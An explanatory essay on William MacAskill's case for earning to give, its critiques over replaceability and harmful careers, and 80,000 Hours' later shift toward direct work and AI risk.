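# William MacAskill on Earning to Give and Career Choice

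## What earning to give is, and why MacAskill thought it could beat charity work

Earning to give means taking a higher-paying job in order to donate a large share of the income. The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill, who has spent most of his career at Oxford, gave the idea its best-known academic defence. He co-founded effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find out how to help others most with a given amount of time and money, and then do it. He also co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity named after roughly the number of hours in a working life, which advises people on how to do good with their careers.

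The usual alternative to earning to give is direct work, which means doing good through the job itself, such as in research, policy or a charity. *Earning to give*, 80,000 Hours' guide to the path, presents Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who worked at Google, as its model case. Kaufman and his wife, Julia Wise, pledged 30% of their income, often aimed for 50%, and had given away about $2 million by the end of 2022. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, gave similar advice in the 18th century, when he told his listeners to gain, save and give all they could. The philosopher Peter Unger also suggested something like it in passing in 1996. MacAskill went further and argued that many graduates would do far more good by giving than by doing charity work.

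### What MacAskill asked

MacAskill set out the full argument in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, published online in 2013 and in print in 2014. He had made the same four arguments in a 2011 draft, *Against the common-sense view of ethical careers*, when he still called the idea "professional philanthropy".

The few philosophers who had written about career choice had mostly asked whether a person may choose a career that isn't altruistic at all. MacAskill starts from someone who has already decided to help, and asks which career that person has most altruistic reason to choose. He sets aside what anyone is obliged to do, and what is best once a person's own happiness counts too. On his account, someone could accept his ranking of careers and do nothing wrong by taking a job near the bottom because the top one would make her miserable.

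Common sense puts charity work at the top, and the usual reason is that charity workers "make a difference". MacAskill accepts the reason and rejects the ranking. His Weak Claim is that donating from a well-paid, morally innocuous career is typically ethically preferable to working in the charity sector. A career is morally innocuous if there is no strong reason against it apart from its overall consequences. He offers engineering, pharmacy, flying planes, private medicine, actuarial work and entrepreneurship as examples. (A bolder thesis, the Strong Claim, extends the argument to some careers that people do object to on moral grounds.)

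MacAskill's test case is a graduate called Sophie, who can work as a doctor for a charity in the developing world, earning an average of $50,000 a year over her lifetime. Or she can take a job with expected average pay of $150,000 a year and donate two thirds of it to the best charities she knows. She has $50,000 a year to live on either way, so the comparison depends on what each career does for other people.

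### The four arguments

MacAskill's simplest argument, which he calls the financial discrepancy argument, is about pay. Sophie's $100,000 covers two charity salaries, so she can fund the person who takes the charity job she would have had, plus a second worker. Considering pay alone, she does twice the good. The exact salaries don't matter to him so long as the expected pay in the lucrative career is much higher. He estimates that charity staff start at about $32,000 and rise to $100,000, while some finance jobs start at about $50,000 before bonuses and rise to hundreds of thousands or millions. He admits that the gap in median earnings may be less than threefold. A few very large incomes pull the average up. An altruist who cares about the expected size of her donations should go by the average, though she will probably earn less than that.

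The fungibility argument is that money can pay for almost anything, so a donor can pick the best cause she knows of, while a job seeker is limited to the jobs that are open. To show how large the difference can be, MacAskill cites the Disease Control Priorities Project, a large comparison of health programmes in poor countries, which found that the very best produced 60 times as much benefit as the median one for the same resources. So if Sophie had to choose between working for the median health charity and funding the best, donating even half a charity worker's salary would do 30 times as much good as taking the job.

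Earning to give also makes it easier to switch causes, which is the core of the uncertainty argument. Over thirty years, new evidence and new moral arguments will probably change anyone's view of which cause matters most. A donor who changes her mind about poverty relief can send next month's money to green technology, but a specialist in poverty relief would find it hard to move to that field.

The replaceability argument depends on the idea of counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens if you take a job and what would have happened otherwise. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* illustrates this with a bystander who pushes paramedics aside to perform CPR, revives the patient and permanently damages the patient's spine. The paramedics would have saved the patient without the injury, so the bystander's counterfactual impact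 is a damaged spine. Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would have done the same job, with similar results, if you hadn't taken it.

MacAskill says charity jobs are competitive, so if Sophie turns hers down, another doctor will take it. If Sophie would save ten lives a week and the other doctor nine, her counterfactual impact is one life a week. Someone else would also take the lucrative job if she turned it down, but that person would probably give very little away, and rarely to the best causes. Nearly all the good Sophie's donations do is therefore additional.

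### Where the factor of 40 comes from

MacAskill holds that these arguments multiply. His guess for a typical graduate, which he calls conservative, is that she could fund two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, while half the benefit of her own charity job would have happened anyway. If *n* is the number of workers she funds, *k* the advantage of their charity over hers, and *u* the share of her own work that nobody would otherwise have done, then

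ratio = (*n* × *k*) / *u* = (2 × 10) / 0.5 = 40.

Parts of this estimate are conservative. Ten is well below 60, and a *u* of one half is generous to charity work, since his own example of the two doctors implies one tenth, which would raise the ratio to 200. The calculation also leaves out the uncertainty argument. But the result is a product of three guesses, so it can change a lot when they change. Only the top row of the table below comes from MacAskill, and the other rows put different numbers into his formula.

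| Case | Workers funded (*n*) | Charity advantage (*k*) | Share of own work not replaced (*u*) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's estimate | 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Nobody would replace Sophie | 2 | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| Sophie can work at the best charity | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| The same, and her donation buys half a comparable worker | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The same again, and nobody would replace her | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

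Most of the 40-to-1 ratio comes from the assumption that Sophie would work at a much worse charity than the ones she would fund. That is realistic for many people, since the best charities are few, may be small or far away, and may not need their skills. But someone who has read enough to choose a charity for her $100,000 could also apply to work there. If that charity would hire her, the factor of ten disappears and the ratio falls to 4.

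How many workers a donation can fund depends on who they are. Paul Christiano (2013), a computer scientist active in the movement, discussed this in rough notes. It seemed plausible at the time that a talented and motivated young person could expect to earn $20 million over a career in finance or technology, which looks like enough to employ several good researchers for life. But a researcher of the same ability could also expect to earn $20 million, and would want a lot of money to give that up.

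Christiano turns this into a test. Let *V* be the value of Sophie's direct work and *S* the salary she could earn elsewhere, and let *V′* and *S′* be the same quantities for the person she would hire. If we ignore living costs, as he does for simplicity, her salary buys *S*/*S′* of that person's time, which produces *V′* × *S*/*S′*. That is more than *V* only if *V′*/*S′* is greater than *V*/*S*. So Sophie should earn and donate only if she has a comparative advantage in earning, meaning that she gives up less value in direct work for each dollar she earns than the person she hires would. High ability alone doesn't give her this advantage, because it raises *V* along with *S*.

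In Sophie's case, if someone equally able insisted on the $150,000 she could earn, her $100,000 would pay for only two thirds of a worker. Christiano adds that people who care about a project are more flexible and creative and work harder in ways no manager can monitor, so a hire motivated by the salary will be worth less. Half a comparable worker is therefore a fair guess, and it brings the ratio down to 1.

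Sources disagree about how often donors can cheaply hire people as able as themselves. The *Earning to give* entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, uses the same test and asks whether the donor could fund at least one nonprofit worker as competent as herself. It says she often could, because pay varies so much between careers. Plenty of able people do work for charity wages, and Sophie was ready to be one of them. Christiano grants this, and says he has seen many people turn down double the salary or more for a career they enjoy. But the job attracts such people, so a donor who wants more of them has to help create jobs they find compelling, and can't simply offer more money. He tentatively concluded that people in the movement undervalued direct work, and that most of them should do it unless they were particularly suited to a lucrative career.

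MacAskill himself adds two further qualifications. First, some people who set out to earn to give will fail to get the lucrative job, burn out in it, or pick up their colleagues' values and keep the money. If Sophie has a 50% chance of sticking to the plan, and does no good when she doesn't, every ratio in the table halves. Second, he does not think everyone should become a donor, since somebody has to do the work that donations pay for. His argument applies to one more person choosing a career now, when the richest tenth receive 57% of the world's income and give little of it to the poor. He notes that his conclusion would no longer hold if they shared it.

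### Would someone else really have done the job?

MacAskill doesn't examine the replaceability step closely enough. He concedes in a footnote that replacement can be "considerably more complex" than the case of the two doctors, but says the complications don't affect the basic philosophical point. That may well be true, but they do change the numerical estimate.

Benjamin Todd, the other main founder of 80,000 Hours, had worked on the complications a year earlier in his thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012). He gave the name Simple Analysis to the method of comparing yourself with the person who would have had your job. This method leaves out what Todd called the Iteration Effect. The person whom Sophie beats to the job takes another job and displaces someone there, who displaces someone else, and so on. Todd's Sophisticated Analysis adds up the effects at every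 link in this chain.

Adding some invented numbers to MacAskill's example of two doctors shows how much this can matter. Suppose that when Sophie takes the charity job, the other doctor goes to a second charity and saves eight lives a week there, replacing a third doctor who would have saved seven and who now leaves the field. The two charities together save 18 lives a week with Sophie and 16 without her, so she adds two lives a week, double what the Simple Analysis gives. If the second charity had no other candidate, its post would have been empty without Sophie. The total without her would then be nine, and she would add nine lives a week, almost as many as the ten she saves directly.

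Todd still thought replaceability mattered. He defended what he called the Dominance Thesis, that the job-related consequences of a career decision, when properly traced, typically settle which option is ethically preferable. These consequences are hard to trace, and the early advice from 80,000 Hours mostly did not trace them. Its post about banking, *The replaceability effect*, mentions this chain of consequences in passing and treats its effects as small because banking is so competitive.

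Economists can avoid following every link by asking how many extra jobs appear when one more person joins a labour market. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) works this out with supply and demand. One more applicant pushes wages down slightly, say from $15.01 to $15.00. If there is an even chance that this drop leads an employer to make one more hire, the newcomer creates half a job in expectation. In general, the expected number of extra jobs is *e*<sub>d</sub> / (*e*<sub>s</sub> + *e*<sub>d</sub>), where *e*<sub>d</sub> measures how strongly employers respond to a change in wages and *e*<sub>s</sub> how strongly workers do. It always falls between zero and one.

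The answer differs a lot by field. Where a regulator caps the number of places, as with medical training in Britain, a newcomer adds almost no one to the workforce. A qualified doctor who stays in the profession adds about half a doctor. In banking and consulting the figure is probably under 0.5, since workers there can easily move to other well-paid jobs. In charities it is perhaps between 0.5 and 1, because people who badly want to work for a charity don't leave when pay falls slightly. These are educated guesses, and 80,000 Hours concedes that there are hardly any measurements for particular industries. But if the extra charity jobs are about as useful as the existing ones, MacAskill's *u* of one half is at the bottom of the plausible range, and the one tenth in his example of the two doctors is well below it.

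Some employers don't have a fixed number of jobs. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn gave the trading company Jane Street as an example of firms that hire everyone who meets their hiring standard, and he argued that a person who joins such a firm takes nobody's place. Christiano replied under the post that the standard itself changes with the supply of good people, so the true effect is probably closer to the supply-and-demand answer than to a whole extra worker. Todd also replied, giving a range of 0.2 to 0.8 extra jobs for ordinary markets. He denied that 80,000 Hours had ever told people that their direct effect in a harmful job was zero because someone else would take it.

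In July 2015 Todd published a correction, 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, which is hard to reconcile with that denial. He wrote that in its early days the organisation had occasionally suggested that a person's direct impact is typically near zero, and had used the point as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. He argued that direct impact is usually well above zero because the employer may find nobody else suitable at that salary, the top candidate may be much better than the next, and the runner-up is free to do something else useful. He added that a large impact is still large after a 50% discount. He apologised, and worried that the argument had put some people off jobs at high-impact organisations, "ironically, including at 80,000 Hours".

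Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020) also discussed replaceability in hiring at effective altruism organisations, in *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*. Todd thought that the best applicant might plausibly achieve twice as much as the next, even with hundreds of applicants. On that assumption, replaceability reduces the best applicant's impact by at most half, and by less once the runner-up's work elsewhere is counted. Arden Koehler, the interviewer, objected that the runner-up may have nowhere good to go if organisations can only absorb so many people. Todd agreed that replaceability matters more in that case. He still thought a correction of about 50% was too small to decide a career, because organisations, and how well a person suits the work, differ by much more than that.

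The table supports him. Removing replaceability entirely reduces MacAskill's 40 to 20, so on his own figures the correction does little damage to the Weak Claim. It matters most when the other factors are already smaller, as they are for someone who could get a job at one of the best charities and couldn't cheaply hire someone as good as herself.

The fungibility and uncertainty arguments never depended on replaceability, so the correction doesn't affect them. Fungibility matters most for people who can't get jobs at the best organisations. On uncertainty, 80,000 Hours still thought in 2015 that flexibility could raise the expected value of donations severalfold. That estimate looks high for people with transferable skills, since a good manager at a pandemic prevention charity could probably run a climate charity. Christiano also doubts that people learn much while waiting to donate, since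 they learn which causes matter largely by working on them.

The financial discrepancy argument still holds too, but only for people with a comparative advantage in earning, a condition Todd put first in his 2015 list of better reasons to earn to give. He called replaceability a relatively weak reason, but he kept the part about donations. Very few people give away 30% or more of their income, so whoever takes the lucrative job in Sophie's place is very unlikely to give the money she would have given.

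## When the well-paid job does harm

Some jobs pay well partly because people object to them, so employers have to offer more to fill them. Someone who takes such a job can therefore give more away. MacAskill's Strong Claim is that donating from a higher-paid but morally controversial career is often ethically preferable to donating from a lower-paid, innocuous one. A career is morally controversial if there is typically a strong reason against it apart from its overall consequences. His examples are jobs in petrochemicals, the arms industry, and some parts of finance, such as wheat speculation that destabilizes prices and hurts poor people.

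MacAskill puts hit men, concentration camp guards, drug dealers and child traffickers in a separate class of reprehensible careers, which he does not defend. He says a morally sensitive person would be very unlikely to bring herself to do such work. If she did, she would find it harder to persuade others to earn to give, and might discredit the idea. He also thinks there are much stronger reasons against these careers that don't depend on overall consequences.

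### Harm that would have happened anyway

Critics usually compare Sophie to a surgeon who kills one person and uses the organs to save five. Almost everyone thinks the surgeon acts wrongly, although more people survive. These critics ask why Sophie's donations would justify helping an oil company warm the planet.

MacAskill replies that if Sophie turns down a job as a petrochemical engineer, someone else will take it. Carbon dioxide harms everyone slightly, so her victims have reason to care only about the total amount emitted. If she causes no more emissions than her replacement would have, nobody is worse off, and the people her donations help are better off. She cares about the climate, so she may even find ways to emit less. MacAskill thinks the world's worst-off people, if they understood all this, would ask her to take the job.

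He compares her with Jim, a character invented by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Jim can save 19 people by killing one person who would be killed anyway. Williams used the case against utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results. But he thought Jim should probably kill the one, and objected only that utilitarianism makes the decision look too easy.

The comparison works only if Sophie's arrival adds nothing to the industry's output. That is doubtful, since 80,000 Hours conceded in 2015 that a skilled job often stays empty when someone turns it down. If one more engineer creates *s* extra jobs on average, and an ordinary engineer's work adds *H* tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, then total emissions rise by *s* × *H* if Sophie works like an ordinary engineer. To avoid any rise, her work must add at least that much less than an ordinary engineer's.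 With Todd's range of 0.2 to 0.8 extra jobs for ordinary markets, she would have to cause between a fifth and four fifths less. The real figure may be lower, because oil output also depends on reserves, investment and demand. But any rise in emissions leaves some people worse off, which would make Sophie's case different from Jim's.

MacAskill notes that people normally think it is fine to emit carbon dioxide if you offset it, so Sophie could spend part of her donations on cutting emissions elsewhere. That would help the same people her job's emissions harm. An arms worker can't offset the harm this way, because a donation to a malaria charity does nothing for the person the weapon kills.

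The socialist Pete Mills raised a different problem in a 2012 exchange in the *Oxford Left Review*, which *Debate between 80,000 hours and a socialist* summarises. He argued that replaceability assumes there will always be bankers, and that people who depend on an industry for their income can't easily campaign against it. Todd and Sebastian Farquhar, writing for 80,000 Hours, agreed that campaigning against banking might eliminate some jobs. So if Sophie would otherwise have been an effective campaigner, comparing her with the next banker leaves out the harm her campaign would have prevented.

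### Harm as a side effect

MacAskill accepts that many jobs aren't like Jim's case. A wheat speculator makes different trades from her replacement, so she harms some people who would otherwise have been fine, even if she does less harm in total. He relies on the difference between intending harm and merely foreseeing it. Unlike the surgeon, who intends to kill, the speculator intends to make money for charity and would switch to a harmless job if it paid as well.

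MacAskill compares a speculator who does less harm than her replacement would to someone who diverts a runaway train from a track with five people on it to a track with one. Most people think that diverting the train is better than doing nothing. On this reasoning, she should prefer the speculator's job even if it pays no more than an innocuous one. He compares a speculator who does at least as much harm as her replacement would to someone who bombs a munitions factory to end a war early, knowing that some civilians will die. That can also be right, but only if the benefit is much greater than the harm. Killing 100 civilians to save 101 would not meet this condition, though he doesn't say what ratio would.

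In *Doing Harm Through Law?*, MacAskill (2013) applies the same reasoning to a corporate lawyer who helps drug companies stop the sale of cheap generic medicines to poor people. He says the harm is a side effect because she only wants the money. That is doubtful, because the bomber would be just as successful if no civilians died, but the lawyer is paid to keep the cheap medicines off the market. She may be sorry that people go without them, but that doesn't show that the harm is a side effect, since the surgeon who kills a patient for organs may also be sorry about the death and want only the organs.

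MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. He also ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. MacAskill thinks Schindler would have been right to stay even if he could have escaped instead, saving far fewer people. He concludes that working for an immoral organisation isn't always immoral, and challenges anyone who objects to harmful careers to explain why Schindler acted well.

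It is easier than MacAskill suggests to admire Schindler but reject the Strong Claim's "often" and think that harmful careers are rarely justified. Schindler was rescuing people from the regime he supplied, and a harmless job elsewhere would not have let him save nearly as many. Sophie can donate to a malaria charity from almost any well-paid job. Schindler was also in charge, whereas an employee who works badly on purpose may lose the salary she meant to donate. The example may also prove too much, since supplying the Nazi army looks more like a reprehensible career than a controversial one.

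### Is any job off limits?

In *If you want to do the most good*, a 2015 post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, a critic argued that replaceability has no moral limit. If a job is justified because someone else would do it and cause more harm, drug dealing could be justified too. The critic also rejected MacAskill's practical reasons for excluding reprehensible careers, arguing that people who do terrible things often think of themselves as good. The Colombian drug lord Pablo Escobar, for example, built houses, health centres and schools. The critic argued that reputation doesn't separate reprehensible careers from acceptable ones either, since many people despised bankers after the 2008 financial crisis, while drug dealers in Mexico and Colombia often had admirers.

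The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied under the post that hit men grossly violate rights, while bankers at most cause harm indirectly. Replaceability could then matter for banking but not for murder. The critic answered with the example of ten hit men who each give the victim a dose of poison too small to kill on its own. Their job still seems reprehensible.

Chappell's distinction is sensible, but MacAskill can't easily adopt it, because he approves of what Jim does. Jim deliberately kills someone, and MacAskill justifies this by saying that the victim would have died anyway. A hit man could say the same about a target whom a rival would otherwise shoot. Jim's case has little bearing on careers if it is a rare emergency, but if it does apply to them, MacAskill has to rely on the practical reasons that the critic disputes.

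The critic also warned that donors can easily count the lives they save, but not the lives their work damages. This is a fair point about finance, though harm that is hard to count could also be overestimated. One commenter cited Adam Smith's argument that speculation in food does not cause hunger, so even the harm in MacAskill's wheat example is in dispute.

Chappell (2023) later defended earning to give in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, calling harmful careers edge cases that distract from the main idea. He thinks most careers are permissible and would have people choose among those. This supports something close to the Weak Claim and doesn't need the Strong Claim.

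### Integrity

A job can also be wrong for a particular person. Williams imagined George, who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job at a factory that makes them. If he refuses, someone more zealous will take the job and do more to advance the weapons. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to refuse, because the work would violate his deepest commitments. MacAskill grants this, so he accepts that doing less harm than your replacement isn't always enough to justify taking a job.

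But he thinks many graduates are not like George. Some have no deep commitment against oil or finance, and others are still working out their commitments. Some have a commitment based on a mistake. A climate campaigner may hate the idea of working for an oil company because such work usually harms the climate. MacAskill says that if she could help the climate more by taking the job and donating, integrity requires her to revise her attitude.

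MacAskill's example is Friedrich Engels, who worked a job he hated at a capitalist firm to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing. MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have. Mills replied in 2012 that combining business with activism drove Engels to depression and illness. MacAskill would count that as a practical risk, not a failure of integrity, but that risk still reduces what a donor can expect to achieve.

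The argument about missing commitments is weaker. Cholbi, in *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, compares choosing a career to choosing a spouse, because both help determine who a person becomes. He uses this to argue that nobody has to choose the career that does the most good. But if a career shapes a person, a graduate with no strong views about oil may adopt her colleagues' views, a danger that MacAskill discusses separately as corruption. Her lack of commitments at 22 therefore doesn't show that the job will suit the person she would want to be at 40.

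### The later advice

Early on, 80,000 Hours was relaxed about controversial work. *Universalisability*, part of its series on immoral industries, advised readers not to rule out a career merely because someone else called it unethical. MacAskill and Todd took a much stricter line in 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, first published in June 2017. They think taking a job that directly does serious harm is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even if the benefits seem to outweigh the harm.

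They now use the surgeon to explain why people should avoid such jobs, whereas MacAskill had argued that many controversial careers are unlike the surgeon's case. They also count harms that remain even if someone else would have taken the job. A harmful job can damage your character and your movement's reputation, and make it more acceptable for others to do the same work without donating. In his paper, MacAskill had raised reputation only as an objection to reprehensible careers. They add that people who think they have found an enormous benefit have usually overestimated it, especially when they stand to gain personally.

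Moral uncertainty is another reason for caution. In a survey of 931 philosophers, only 24% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the view that only results matter. MacAskill and Todd advise people who hold that view to allow for the chance that they are wrong, particularly since they can often find a harmless job that is almost as good.

They also suggest how much larger the benefits must be than the harm, which the paper did not do. Their rough impression is that many philosophers would allow serious harm when the benefits are about 100 times larger, though some would accept 10 times and others would demand more than 1,000. For harm that is a side effect, benefits two to five times larger may be enough. But below 100 times, they say it is probably best to refuse if the victims don't consent or if the job exploits people. The wheat speculator may fail this test, because people who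 can't afford bread never agreed to her trades.

Their list of jobs that probably do too much harm even if you donate includes weapons development, and they say oil and gas might belong there too. MacAskill had used both industries among his three examples of controversial careers. They admit that the list is guesswork. They now treat Schindler's case as an exception for emergencies, and they rule out fraud in any job.

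They still allow some jobs in finance. Their example is someone who earns $200,000 and donates $50,000 a year. They measure benefits and harms against the value of giving a dollar to a random American, and estimate that a dollar to the Against Malaria Foundation does 80 times as much good. By that measure, the donations are worth $4 million a year, more than 50 times the harm done by an average finance worker, which they put at about $70,000 a year.

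But this assumes that the victims are Americans. MacAskill and Todd value a dollar given to a very poor household at least 20 times as much as a dollar given to an American. If a wheat speculator cost such households $70,000 a year, the harm on their scale would equal a loss of at least $1.4 million to Americans, and her donations would do less than three times as much good as her work did harm. The case for an average job in finance therefore doesn't apply to the example in MacAskill's paper.

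### Jobs at AI companies

80,000 Hours now faces the same question about the companies that build the most capable AI systems. It worries that these companies could cause a catastrophe by building powerful systems before anyone knows how to make them safe. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024) answers "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours recommends some jobs in safety research, security and governance, which may reduce the danger even if the company as a whole increases it. It advises people to avoid most other roles, from building more powerful models to sales, unless they trust the leadership enough to want the company to succeed.

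80,000 Hours also rejects the defence MacAskill gave for the petrochemical engineer. Someone who gets an offer is probably better at the job than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that these companies are short of talent, so another employee means more work gets done. Even if the work would happen anyway, 80,000 Hours sees a strong common-sense case for not doing it yourself. It mentions that well-paid staff could donate a lot, but warns that the pay also makes it hard to leave.

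Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, wrote that events over the previous year had made 80,000 Hours more concerned about such jobs. Some critics wanted it to go further. Raemon (2024), in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, accused OpenAI of recklessness and manipulation. 80,000 Hours continued to list selected roles there. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the EA Forum, advises against working at any frontier lab, arguing that the labs' main product is research that brings dangerous systems closer.

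The case for exceptions is strongest in security, because 80,000 Hours thinks protecting powerful models from theft is useful no matter how irresponsible their owner is. Safety research is harder to judge. 80,000 Hours gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. It has helped developers control their models, but it has also made the models more useful and arguably sped up the whole field.

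## Why 80,000 Hours moved its advice from donating to direct work

### The early publicity

80,000 Hours first presented itself to the public with the example of the ethical banker, who gives much of his pay away. It advertised MacAskill's launch interview on the BBC radio programme *Today* by comparing this banker with a charity worker. In Practical Ethics' *Banking as an ethical career* (2011), MacAskill reported that these arguments had convinced more than 40 people, who became the organisation's first community.

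MacAskill (2013) argued for earning to give on the business site Quartz, in *To save the world, don’t get a job at a charity*, whose full headline recommended working on Wall Street instead. He wrote that the charitable sector was "people-rich but money-poor", in a passage that The Dish's *Getting Rich To Give It Away* (2013) reprinted. The Takeaway's *Want to Give Back?* (2013) presented much the same argument to American radio listeners on the day the article came out.

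In July 2015 MacAskill wrote a post for 80,000 Hours saying that only a small proportion of people should earn to give in the long term. He admitted that the organisation had at first led heavily with earning to give "as a marketing strategy", and that this may have been a mistake. The phrase caused trouble, and a few days later he explained that 80,000 Hours had often used earning to give as its main example and had let journalists focus on it. He gave his 2012 article for *Oxford Philosophy* as a typical case. It opened with the general idea of taking influential positions, then compared earning to give with charity work, and mentioned politics and research only briefly.

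MacAskill said he regretted presenting earning to give this way. He hadn't realised how well the idea would stick compared with everything else 80,000 Hours recommended, or that he would have to steer journalists away from it. He denied setting out to mislead anyone. But the emphasis wasn't only marketing, since he also said that 80,000 Hours used to believe a large proportion of people should earn to give. By July 2015, according to Practical Ethics, its 2012 page on earning to give carried a warning that it no longer fully reflected the organisation's views.

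### Four colleagues and a number

MacAskill polled the 80,000 Hours team to show how far opinion had moved. He asked what share of altruistic graduates of good universities who were open to any career should, at the current margin, aim to earn to give in the long term. His own answer was 15%, while Todd said 20%, Rob Wiblin 10% and Roman Duda 15%. MacAskill called this a straw poll and gave no calculation for the numbers.

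His main reason was that organisations in effective altruism mostly reported being talent-constrained, meaning a lack of suitable people held them back more than a lack of money. This and his seemingly opposite claim to Quartz readers could both be true, because the earlier claim was about charities in general and the later one was about a small group of organisations that the movement's donors already favoured.

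Those donors were also doing well. Some could already pay several salaries each, and would be able to pay more as their careers advanced. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, planned to spend most of its billions over the next 30 to 40 years, and would need able people to spend them well. MacAskill thought good ideas generally found funding. Within a few years, GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, was transferring $7 million a year. Research on making AI safe had been extremely niche two years earlier, but now Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that advised Good Ventures, were putting millions into it.

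MacAskill's most interesting reason is that many people will donate regardless of what anyone advises. They want to do good but wouldn't enjoy charity work or can't fit it into their lives, and some of them like a job that pays well. So a person who is really open to any career should probably do something that fewer people are willing to do.

He added that anyone who thinks cash transfers to the very poor are among the best uses of money should want more than 10% of these graduates to earn to give, because transfers can absorb so much of it. He also thought the shortage of talent might be temporary, since small fields such as AI safety could grow and need much more money. He still thought far too few altruistic people outside the movement considered earning to give.

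### Hurford's reply

Peter Hurford, an active member of the movement, replied that 15% was far too low. He suggested 50% for the movement as a whole, or even 80%. He reached these figures by comparing the money each charity worker could put to use with the money each donor gave.

The Against Malaria Foundation had two full-time staff and could have used about $5 million more in 2015, or $2.5 million per staff member. One survey put the average donation of people earning to give at $9,500 a year. On those figures, it takes 263 donors to provide the money one staff member could use, so 99.6% of people should earn to give. For a low estimate, Hurford assumed that GiveDirectly could use only $40,000 per staff member and that donors would give an optimistic $56,000. He calculated that 29% of people would then be donors, but the correct share is 42%, because his assumptions imply one donor for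 every 1.4 workers. Even his low estimate was therefore well above 15%.

Hurford admitted that new charity workers would not create funding opportunities nearly as fast as the Malaria Foundation. His argument about salaries is stronger. He thought that if 15 people earned to give for every 85 who did direct work, and each direct worker cost $50,000 a year, each donor would have to give over $330,000 a year. Dividing 85 salaries among 15 donors gives about $283,000, which is still 17 times the $16,500 that people earning to give donated on average in 2014, according to 80,000 Hours.

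This gap shrinks if somebody else pays the workers, and Good Ventures could pay many of them. One commenter preferred a share of 25 to 50% earning to give, because people who go into politics, universities or journalism draw little on the movement's money. Hurford and 80,000 Hours were also answering different questions. Hurford considered the whole movement, including people who would never want or get a charity job, while the 80,000 Hours poll was about one more graduate who would take any job. Half of a movement's members could sensibly earn to give while it advised most graduates of that kind to do something else.

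### Jane and Joe

By August 2016 MacAskill was worried that people were overcorrecting. He still thought that about 15% should earn to give in the long term, but only 10% of those at EA Global, the movement's main conference, planned to. In an informal survey there, organisations said their shortage of people was only slightly worse than their shortage of money. He advised those with the strongest comparative advantage in earning, such as quantitative traders, to wait a year or two before switching to direct work.

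He illustrated comparative advantage with two people. Jane can donate $100,000 a year or write eight research papers. Joe can donate $50,000 or write three papers of the same quality. Jane is better at both, but she gives up eight papers for every $100,000 she donates, while Joe gives up only six. So Joe should earn and Jane should do research. The gain is easy to see if the two of them want to donate $50,000 a year between them:

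| Who earns the $50,000 | Jane's papers | Joe's papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe, working all year | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Jane, working half the year | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The example shows which of them should be the first to earn to give, but how many people should do so depends on how much good the money can do. If $100,000 does as much good as seven papers, Joe should earn to give and Jane shouldn't. If it does as much good as nine, both should, and if it does only as much as five, neither should.

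Most of MacAskill's other points in 2016 were reasons to think money was worth more than people had begun to assume. Open Philanthropy might disagree with a donor about which causes deserve more, or change its mind later. It might overlook small projects. It might also cap its funding at a fixed share of a charity's budget, so that each dollar from another donor would let it give more. Many charities paid well below market rates and could hire more experienced people with more money. This point makes the talent shortage look less like a separate problem, since an employer who can't find good people at a low salary is partly short of money.

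MacAskill said he wouldn't be surprised if, in a few years, the movement was again stressing its lack of funds. He also disclosed that he ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, which depended on the movement's donors, so he had some interest in those donors not all quitting their jobs.

He added that someone with a brilliant opportunity to earn shouldn't necessarily take it if they have other brilliant opportunities. He thought it plausible that a person concerned about AI safety should work on it at an AI lab, if they could, rather than take a great job in quantitative trading. He didn't discuss whether working at such a lab might do harm.

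80,000 Hours gives similar advice in its current guide to earning to give. It doesn't think the path is usually the best one, but recommends it to people who suit a high-paying job and have no equally good alternative. It also suggests asking an organisation whether it would rather employ you or receive, say, $30,000 a year from you. Kaufman, the guide's model donor, moved to direct work himself in 2022, when he left Google to work on a system that monitors wastewater for signs of new pandemics. He and Wise now donate much less and expect to do most of their good through their jobs.

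### The turn to advanced AI

80,000 Hours has ranked the risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. In April 2025 it decided to focus nearly all its new effort on those risks, and explained why in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. 80,000 Hours thought AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, that few people were working on the risks, and that there was still time to influence the outcome before laws and norms were settled. It would do little or no new research into careers unrelated to AI. It called this a bet, and still didn't think everyone who wants to do the most good should work on AI.

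The page originally discussed AGI arriving by 2030. Since early 2026, 80,000 Hours has considered AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period more than a 50% chance. Either timeline counts against slow plans, because someone who spends ten years working her way up in a bank does most of her giving after that, when many of the decisions 80,000 Hours cares about may already have been made.

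MacAskill's own views partly overlap with this. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had changed his mind about timing and now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. In *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argued that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. Governments and companies would then face one hard-to-reverse decision after another. Alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, would be only one of the problems.

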